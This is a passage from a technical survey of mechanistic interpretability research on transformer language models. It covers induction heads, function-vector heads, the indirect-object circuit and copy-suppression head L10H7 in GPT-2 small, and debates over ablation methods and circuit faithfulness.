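| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" takes one alternative explanation most seriously, that other kinds of composition between heads might form during the same sudden improvement in in-context learning. Larger models have more heads available for these other kinds, so above some size they could together matter more than induction.

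Oddly, after the jump, a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same in-context learning score. The larger model predicted better throughout, but most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens of a text. Computing the score from positions other than 50 and 500 made little difference. Large models are far better than tiny ones at picking up a task from a few examples, so the score must leave out something important.

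### Heads that carry a summary of the task

Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. The prompt might list ten words with their opposites, then give an eleventh word alone. Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that a model's activations on such a prompt contain a compact summary of the task, which Todd's group called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

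Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that carry these vectors. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, all four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Their 45 tasks included translation, naming a country's capital and picking the fruit from a list.

To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output $\bar{a}^{t}$ on normal prompts for a task $t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's score was how much this helped the model produce the right answer $y$:

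$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y],$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. This is a form of activation patching. The induction score, by contrast, only records where a head attends.

They took the top 2% of heads on each score, which is about three heads in GPT-2 small. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating the best induction heads would therefore also remove some of the model's ability to carry task summaries.

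Simple ablations gave a mixed result for this reason. Yin and Steinhardt replaced between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with their average output and tested it on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to identify function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did. As they removed more heads, the effects of the two ablations became more similar, and the two lists of heads overlapped more.

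They then repeated the test without removing heads that belonged to both groups. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, models above 1 billion parameters did about as well as with random heads removed. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Few-shot accuracy in the larger models therefore depends mainly on function-vector heads.

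The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures whether a head helps with few-shot tasks. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Even so, the bias would not explain why removing pure induction heads from the larger models did no more harm than removing random heads.

### Two measures of in-context learning

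Yin and Steinhardt also measured how their ablations changed the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. Here the result was reversed in models with at least 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although less so as models got larger. The two studies therefore mostly measured different abilities.

Induction heads should help more in a long article than in a list of opposites. By the 500th token of an article, many names and phrases have already appeared, and an induction head lowers the loss whenever one of them returns. In a list of opposites, the last word is usually new. If it is "fast", there is no earlier "fast" to match, and the answer "slow" may appear nowhere in the prompt. Literal induction then has nothing to copy, but a summary of the task would still be useful.

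In the smallest models Yin and Steinhardt tested, including GPT-2 small, neither kind of ablation clearly affected the loss difference, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found a very large effect in small attention-only models. The conditions differed, since GPT-2 small has MLPs and more layers, and Yin and Steinhardt had left the strongest function-vector heads in place. The finding that induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning in a two- or three-layer attention-only model may not extend to GPT-2 small.

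Induction could still matter while a model is learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, which is close to the period that Olsson and colleagues identified. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards. Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

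Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but this does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another possibility is that function-vector heads are polysemantic and still do induction alongside other things, which would lower their induction scores. However, removing function-vector heads with little sign of induction still seriously reduced few-shot accuracy, which is evidence against this second explanation. A good test of the stepping-stone idea would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

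### Having induction heads and depending on them

If induction limited few-shot learning, extra training on induction should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, some on ordinary text alone and others with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 in their original order, in reverse, or in one of these two orders chosen at random. Exercises accompanied half of the texts at first, and the proportion fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

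At the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced strong induction heads two or three layers earlier, and slightly more of them. At 1 billion parameters, the model without exercises had the earlier and higher peaks. Practice at copying backwards had almost no effect, and backward-copying scores stayed at or below about 0.04 in every model.

Few-shot performance did not improve consistently. Scores on standard benchmarks were almost the same with and without the exercises (24.3 against 24.2 for the best case at 1 billion parameters). On simple tasks like those Yin and Steinhardt used, the largest model did best without the exercises. The exercises also made models worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because they replaced some of it.

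Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads, which in practice meant one from each layer, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks, with the result for random heads in brackets.

| Training | 130 million parameters | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
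| Ordinary text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With forward copying | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With backward copying | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

At every size, the model trained on ordinary text lost the most accuracy. Sabry and Belz conclude that a model can have induction heads without depending on them much, and that the exercises tended to create heads that could stand in for one another.

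The distinction is useful, but these figures are noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest model raised its accuracy by 17%, so differences of a few points mean little. Subtracting the effect of random removal changes the order at 500 million parameters. By that measure, the model with forward copying lost 14.1 points and the one trained on ordinary text lost 10.4.

The drops also don't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding about few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so some of the heads they removed may have been both induction heads and function-vector heads. They also examined the heads only at the end of training, so it is unclear whether the exercises created the spare induction heads early on or copying spread to more heads later.

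## Indirect-object heads: choosing the right name in GPT-2 small

Induction heads usually make a model more likely to repeat itself, but in GPT-2 small they also help it avoid a repetition. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they traced how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is giving the drink.

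Wang and colleagues generated prompts of this kind from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and this difference is the usual measure of success on the task. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since many words besides a name can follow "to".

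One can find the right name by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads do something close to this.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The model first has to detect that "John" has appeared before. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first one. The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 attend to "went", the word after the first "John", because the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 have marked it as following that name. In other text, this would help the model predict "went" again, but here later heads use the induction heads' output as evidence that "John" is a repeat and to locate its first occurrence.

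The model has to predict a name after the final word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"), L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, attend from this position to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They copy the information about the repeat to the final position, where it enters the queries of three name-mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. This information makes "John" a worse match for those queries, so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and copy that name to the output.

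Which name the name movers copy depends on where they attend, and they would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and passed it through each head's OV circuit, as if the head attended to nothing else. For all three name movers, the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

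### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching cannot distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that only redirects another head, so Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test one link at a time. To find out whether L8H6 affects the name movers' queries, for example, they would take these steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Record every head's output on both.
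2. Run the original prompt again, with L8H6's output taken from the three-name version and every other head's output frozen at its original value. Record the queries that the name movers would compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the name movers those queries, and let everything after them run normally.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route from L8H6 to the name movers through a third head, but the signal can still pass through MLPs. If the logit difference falls in the last run, the link matters for the task.

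They worked backwards from the output. They first tested each head's link to the final residual stream and found the three name movers, along with two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. They then tested links to the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. When they patched the links from all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Finally, they tested links to the S-inhibition heads' values and found the duplicate-token and induction heads.

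### A name signal and a position signal

The S-inhibition heads could carry the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output on the original prompt with their output on altered prompts. In one altered prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" is still the repeated name, but it first appears where "Mary" stands in the original. Moving the heads' output from this prompt into the original keeps the name signal but reverses the position signal.

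The table shows the average logit difference after each kind of replacement. A negative number means that the model preferred the wrong name.

| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Signal for an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed name signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the name signal alone halved the logit difference, while reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model prefer "John". The two effects roughly add up:

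$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error of this formula is 7% of the normal logit difference.

The position signal originates in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in their output lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Altering only the name had less than 8% of that effect. The signal probably records the distance between the two "Johns" rather than their absolute positions, because output from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the names worked just as well. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode a location.

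Since position matters this much, the model may process "Mary and John" slightly differently from "John and Mary". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) examined both orders using sparse autoencoder features. These features are directions in a model's activations that a second trained network finds, and they often match a nameable concept. The results largely agreed with the circuit of heads but also showed subtle differences between the two orders that earlier work had not distinguished.

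### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do in this task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
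| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are removed |

Some heads fit their class better than others. L5H8 and L5H9 attend only partly to the expected word. Unlike the other duplicate-token heads, L0H10 did not respond to repeated random tokens. In ordinary text it mostly attends to its own position, except when a name is repeated. Yamagiwa and colleagues recomputed the scores and put L0H5 in the class instead. Their comparison of weights supports the later part of the circuit, since L8H10 writes to directions that overlap strongly with those that the queries of L9H6 and two backup name movers, L10H1 and L10H6, read from.

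Wang and colleagues found the backup heads after removing all three name movers, which barely lowered the logit difference. They repeated the path patching with the name movers removed and kept eight heads whose direct effect was above 2%, a threshold they chose arbitrarily. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, L10H2 and L11H9 attend about equally to both names and copy both, L11H2 prefers the first "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery by lowering the right name's logit less than before, and one of them, L10H7, even began to help.

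Wang and colleagues suggest that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. They did not test this, but looking for backups in a model trained without dropout would be a good way to do so.

### Faithful, but not complete

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three criteria. They replaced every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name sentences. They wrote $F(C)$ for the resulting average logit difference of the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ for that of the full model $M$.

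**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model. The gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the two to stay similar after the same damage. For any set of heads $K$ within the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that those heads are removed. Suppose that a model has two separate mechanisms, each able to do the whole task. A circuit containing only one of them would be faithful, but removing that mechanism would leave the circuit with nothing and the model still working. The indirect-object circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed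 heads from several classes, such as L9H9, L9H6, L5H8, L5H5 and L2H2, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing.

**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to make some difference. For each head $v$, they looked for a set $K$ whose removal made $v$ important:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a head can meet it by lowering the logit difference. For example, with L9H9 and L10H0 already removed, removing L9H6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

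A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers or the less typical heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would be the better explanation. The other 13 heads are worth including because the smaller circuit diverged from the model more easily when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them, although the targeted search found equally large failures in both circuits.

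The circuit also relies on MLPs, which the list leaves out. Wang and colleagues left all of them running in these tests. Removing any single MLP after the first made little difference, but removing all the MLPs after the first together made the wrong name more likely than the right one, with a logit difference of −1.1.

### What an ablation leaves in place

A figure like 87% depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

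- whether to divide the model into whole heads, parts of heads, or smaller units
- whether to remove a component altogether or only its links to particular later components
- whether to replace its activation with zero, noise, an average, or its value on another prompt
- whether to do so at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

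Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different combination of method choices. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of links between heads but tested it by removing whole heads at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues retested this circuit and two others, small, reasonable changes of method often led to very different scores.

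The choice of replacement also determines what the circuit has to do. With the three-name averages, the circuit only has to work out which name comes next, because the averages already supply the rest. With averages from unrelated text, the circuit would have a harder task.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a case in which the ablation revealed the right name. They changed the prompts so that this name was also repeated, adding "Mary was happy" just before the sentence in which John gives the drink. Ruling out every repeated name then leaves no name to choose. In another version, "Mary" appears three times. They tested the full model and the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

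| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On prompts that repeat both names, the isolated circuit did far better than the full model. In the full model, L8H6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", because both are repeats. But Wang and colleagues defined the circuit for prompts that repeat only "John", so it includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". At every other position, the test replaces their output with an average. The S-inhibition heads can therefore detect only the repeat of "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the circuit is bound to avoid it. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after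 the label for the second occurrence of the subject. It doesn't show up on the original prompts, because they repeat only one name.

When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same heads as before, with extra links from the added words. The circuits shared 92% of their links with the original circuit when "Mary" appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. The model still favored "Mary" by a logit difference of 2.118, which gives it about 89% of the probability that the two names share. Simply crossing out repeated names cannot explain how the model does this well.

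Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts on the full model. With "Mary" repeated in an extra sentence, it ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the repeated "Mary" caused the extra errors, not the length of the prompt. The model clearly relies on detecting repeats, even though the three-step procedure is too simple.

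### The channel between inhibition and name-mover heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that each S-inhibition head uses only one or two of the 64 dimensions it can write to when it sends its signal to the name movers.

They started with a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how strongly two heads are connected through their weights. For an earlier head's OV matrix and a later head's QK matrix, it is

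$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}\, W_{QK} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For whole heads the score was too noisy to be useful. Heads known to work together often scored no higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 simpler ones:

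$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each component reads from a single direction, $u_k$, and writes to a single direction, $v_k$, with strength $s_k$. The connections now stood out. One component of L8H6 had a score with the name mover L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for L8H6's components. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each.

To test whether these components mattered, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights one at a time. They measured how much more L9H9 attended to the right name than to the first occurrence of the wrong one. Deleting the dominant component of a single S-inhibition head reduced this preference by 7–14%, except in L7H3, where the deletion had little effect.

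They also controlled the channel directly by replacing L8H10's output with a multiple of one fixed vector, the direction that the head's dominant component writes to. Multiples in one direction made L9H9 avoid whichever name came first in the sentence, and multiples in the opposite direction made it avoid the second. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained nothing about Mary or John, so this must be a position signal. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that position matters more than the name itself.

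The channel affects the answer as well as the attention. When Merullo and colleagues moved only the channel's contents from one prompt into a slightly different one, the logit difference fell by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. Directly optimising a single vector for this purpose reduced the logit difference by 111.5% and switched the name in 45.1% of cases, so the channel achieves most of the effect that a single vector can.

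### Recalling an item from a list

In ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active where a repetition would be a mistake. In a list, for instance, they attend from a comma to the items already mentioned. Merullo and colleagues designed a test for this that begins with a shopping list: "I will buy a plate, a pear, a pen, and a textbook." It continues, "First, I will get the plate, the pen, the pear, and then the", and the model has to supply "textbook". The second list is in a different order, so an induction head cannot just copy the next word from the first.

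GPT-2 small gets worse at this task as the list grows, and it tends to choose the last item of the original list even when that is wrong. With more than two items, adjusting only one S-inhibition component could make L9H9 attend to the first or last item, but rarely to those in between.

Adjusting three components together gave much finer control. The researchers tried a grid of settings for the three components and recorded which item L9H9 attended to most at each point. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew, and they began to break up at around nine or ten items. This could explain why long lists are difficult for the model, since the channel has less room to distinguish one position from the next.

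Setting the channel to the region for the right item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three items. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Choosing the region requires knowing where the right answer is, so this is not a practical way to improve the model's recall. It does show that the channel can direct copying from a list as well as from a pair of names. Even with this setting, the model failed on about half of the eight-item lists, which fits the idea that the channel becomes crowded.

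### The same heads in acronyms

Several heads from the indirect-object circuit also help GPT-2 small form acronyms. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how the model abbreviates a three-word phrase, one letter at a time. So that it couldn't rely on memory, they used 800 invented phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)", in which every capital letter is a separate token.

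Eight heads form a circuit for completing acronyms, identified through activation patching that changed the current word, the earlier words or the letters already written. Four "letter-mover" heads, L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4, attend from the last token written to the capital letter that comes next and copy it. L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 carry information about the previous word forward, and L5H8 helps move it to the acronym. With every other head replaced by its average output, these eight did the task slightly better than the full model.

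Five of the eight heads (L2H2, L4H11, L5H8, L9H9 and L10H10) are also in the indirect-object circuit. If the two lists were unrelated, we would expect them to share only one or two heads. L9H9 has much the same job in both circuits, copying a name in the indirect-object task and a letter in the other. L10H10 is only a backup in the indirect-object task but is one of the main heads here. The most important letter mover, L8H11, is not in the indirect-object circuit.

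Letter movers have to do slightly more than copy, because the "W" that begins " Wreck" has a leading space and is a different token from the "W" in "WVZ", which has none. García-Carrasco and colleagues multiplied out the four heads' OV circuits and found that together they convert a capital letter with a space into the same letter without one. The pattern was faint in L8H11 alone.

To choose the first letter, the heads also need information about which word comes first. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals hardly changed where L8H11 attended. But earlier heads attend less to the first token of the text from later positions, which gives later heads another source of information about position. Swapping those attention weights as well as the position vectors made L8H11 attend to the third word's capital instead of the first word's.

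Although these two circuits share heads, there is reason to be cautious about giving each head one permanent label. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments, and had it describe the heads in six published circuits, including both of these. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but this is weak confirmation because the model seemed to have memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks.

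Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. Other researchers had labelled its head L2H6 a previous-token head on the indirect-object task, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may describe what the head does in one kind of sentence but little of what it does elsewhere.

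### Why three heads can be enough

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, reported that three heads are enough to determine GPT-2 small's answer on the indirect-object task. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the repeated name. In one prompt John gives the drink, so the answer is "Mary", and in the other Mary gives it, so the answer is "John". They ran the first prompt but replaced the output of a set of heads at the last token with their output on the second. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. For a set of heads $S$, let $\mu_S$ be the share of prompt pairs on which the swap succeeds. The size of the circuit is then

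$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\},$$

the smallest number of heads that succeeds on more than a chosen share $\tau$ of the pairs, here 90%.

He and colleagues tested every head and all 10,296 pairs of heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. The best single head succeeded on 7% and the best pair on 47%. They also tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads and found one set of three that succeeded on 90.5%. Three is therefore the fewest heads that can reach 90% on these prompts. The smallest set among those 14 that reaches 95% has four heads.

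Swapping only three heads can be enough because all three (L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) are S-inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend. The rest of the model runs normally during the swap, so once the S-inhibition heads' output marks "Mary" as the repeated name, the name movers attend to "John" and copy it. Changing the answer through the name movers would probably require swapping more heads, because several of them copy the same name at once.

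Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads is meant to cover all the heads that take part in the task, including those that matter only when others fail. It covers every position in the sentence, and they tested it by removing the heads that are not on it. He and colleagues looked only at the last token, so their count could not include the heads that detect the repetition at the second "John". Those heads act before the swap takes place, and their output is part of what the three heads carry. The result does not suggest that three heads could do the task if the other 141 were removed. The two findings are compatible, since the choice of name has to pass through the S-inhibition heads, which are a small part of the larger circuit.

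Getting the exact count also requires careful measurement, especially near the threshold. In He and colleagues' simulations, researchers who tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts would have had a 38% chance of accepting a claim that was false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the chance would still have been 16%.

### Other training runs, other circuits

He and colleagues repeated the count on five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, which a Stanford project had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. All five got at least 98.9% of prompts right. Each needed only two heads, and in each model exactly one pair was enough, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. These models also differ from OpenAI's in training data and in a detail of attention scaling, so chance alone may not explain why they need two heads rather than three.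 But a diagram of the circuit in OpenAI's model clearly does not describe every model of the same design.

Ten training runs of Pythia-160M allow a fairer comparison, because they differ only in their random seeds. The number of heads needed varied even more:

| Heads in the smallest set found | Number of runs | Accuracy on the task | Success of the best single head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97.9–99.1% | 97.8–99.4% |
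| 2 | 4 | 96.0–98.9% | 61.4–88.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 90.6–98.6% | 23.6–75.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 97.0% | 28.9% |

The counts of one, two and three are exact for the 1,000 prompt pairs tested. In the run that needed five heads, no pair was enough, but the search did not cover every set of three or four, so the true number could be smaller.

The circuit can also change within one run while accuracy stays almost the same. He and colleagues followed the run in the last row of the table through 29 saved versions of the model. From step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. The best single head succeeded on 93% of prompt pairs at its peak and 29% at the end, while the smallest set of heads found grew from one to five. This growth was not steady, and the size of the set went up or down twelve times between consecutive saved versions.

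The task seems to depend on a few heads in larger models too. He and colleagues tested seven chat-trained models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the same sentences, given as plain text. In each model, three to seven heads at the last token were enough to change the answer on more than 90% of prompts. In the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, seven of the 784 heads were enough.

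## Head L10H7 in GPT-2 small: lowering the odds of repeating a word

In *Copy Suppression* (2024, first released in 2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied L10H7 on ordinary web text. They found that it mainly makes the model less likely to repeat a word that earlier components are already copying from the text, and that this improves the model's predictions on average. In the indirect-object task, the head attends to the right name and lowers its logit, which looks like a fault if that task is considered alone.

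Their opening example is "All's fair in love and". The process, which they call copy suppression, has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict "love", which has just appeared in the sentence. By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" already contains this prediction.
2. L10H7's query at "and" matches the earlier "love", so the head attends to it.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

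The model then predicts "war". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their informal account of the work, that without L10H7 the model continues "love and love".

Lowering one token's logit raises the probability of every other token, so L10H7 can make "war" more likely without encoding the proverb. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model would otherwise give "love" 50%, "war" 30% and all other tokens combined 20%. If L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probability of "love" falls to about 27% and that of "war" rises to about 44%.

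Removing the head's direct contribution to the output raised the model's average loss by only about 0.010, from roughly 3.03. Across all the text, the head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, and half of its benefit came from the 5% of predictions where it helped most. McDougall and colleagues sampled from that 5% and found that 80% of the cases met a strict version of the three steps. The repeated word had to be among the model's top ten predictions just before L10H7, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. In one case, the head helped the model follow "successfully stopped cocaine and" with "alcohol" instead of a second "cocaine".

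### Evidence from the weights

To find out whether L10H7 could do this for any word, McDougall and colleagues calculated what its weights do to each token in the vocabulary. They represented a token $t$ by its vector after the model's first MLP, written here as $e_t$. If the head attends only to $t$, its OV circuit changes the logit of a token $w$ by

$$e_t\, W_{OV} \cdot W_U[w],$$

ignoring layer normalization. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that this lowered most, out of 50,257. The result was similar on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.2% of cases. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "in". Seeing one of these words says little about whether it will come up again, so the model has less reason to copy it in the first place.

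For the QK circuit, they calculated how well a predicted token $p$ matches an earlier token $t$:

$$W_U[p]\, W_{QK}\, e_t^{\top}.$$

When the query was a predicted token's vector, L10H7's best match was that same token 95.7% of the time. The match was much weaker when McDougall and colleagues instead used the vector of a word in the text as the query. L10H7 therefore responds to what the model is about to output, unlike a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current word. The second test was needed because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to turn its final vector into logits, so a head that simply matched similar vectors might also appear to respond to predictions.

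### Keeping only copy suppression

Next, they removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This involved two cuts to the running model:

- **What the head reads.** At each position, they kept the contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. They replaced the rest with averages.
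- **What the head writes.** From each attended token, they kept only the part of the output that directly lowers that token's own logit.

In the proverb, this keeps the effect of "love" on the logit of "love" and little else. They measured the change in the model's probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_{w} \pi(w) \log \frac{\pi(w)}{\pi'(w)}.$$

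Here $\pi$ is the normal model's prediction and $\pi'$ is the prediction after the ablation. They averaged this over web text and compared it with the result of removing the head's whole direct effect:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{direct effect removed}}}.$$

The share was 76.9%. In the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

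Restricting what the head writes caused most of the shortfall, leaving 81.1% of the effect when applied alone, compared with 95.2% when only what the head reads was restricted. One reason may be that L10H7 also suppresses related forms of a word, and restricting what it writes removes this suppression. For example, after a text mentions "prisons", the head lowers the logit of "prison". In 42% of the real-text cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended token, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another form of the verb. This still seems to be copy suppression, only broader than the strict definition.

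The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. KL divergence gives most weight to tokens that the model already considers likely, so it can miss a change to a correct token that the model considers unlikely. The ablation preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but improvements and harms cancel out in this average. When McDougall and colleagues counted the size of every change regardless of direction, the share was only 45%. The test is also fairly lenient, since many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50%, although none scored as high as L10H7.

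A stricter test by McDougall and colleagues left more of L10H7's effect unexplained. They recalculated the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream that points towards each candidate word's logit. This should have been enough if the head relied only on the model's current prediction, but it preserved just 25% of the effect. Including related word forms and fitting an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head had attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests that the method was missing copy suppression of names rather than an unrelated function. But the query clearly contains other information that matters, which they could not identify. There is good evidence that L10H7 suppresses words the model is about to repeat, but how it detects those words is only partly understood.

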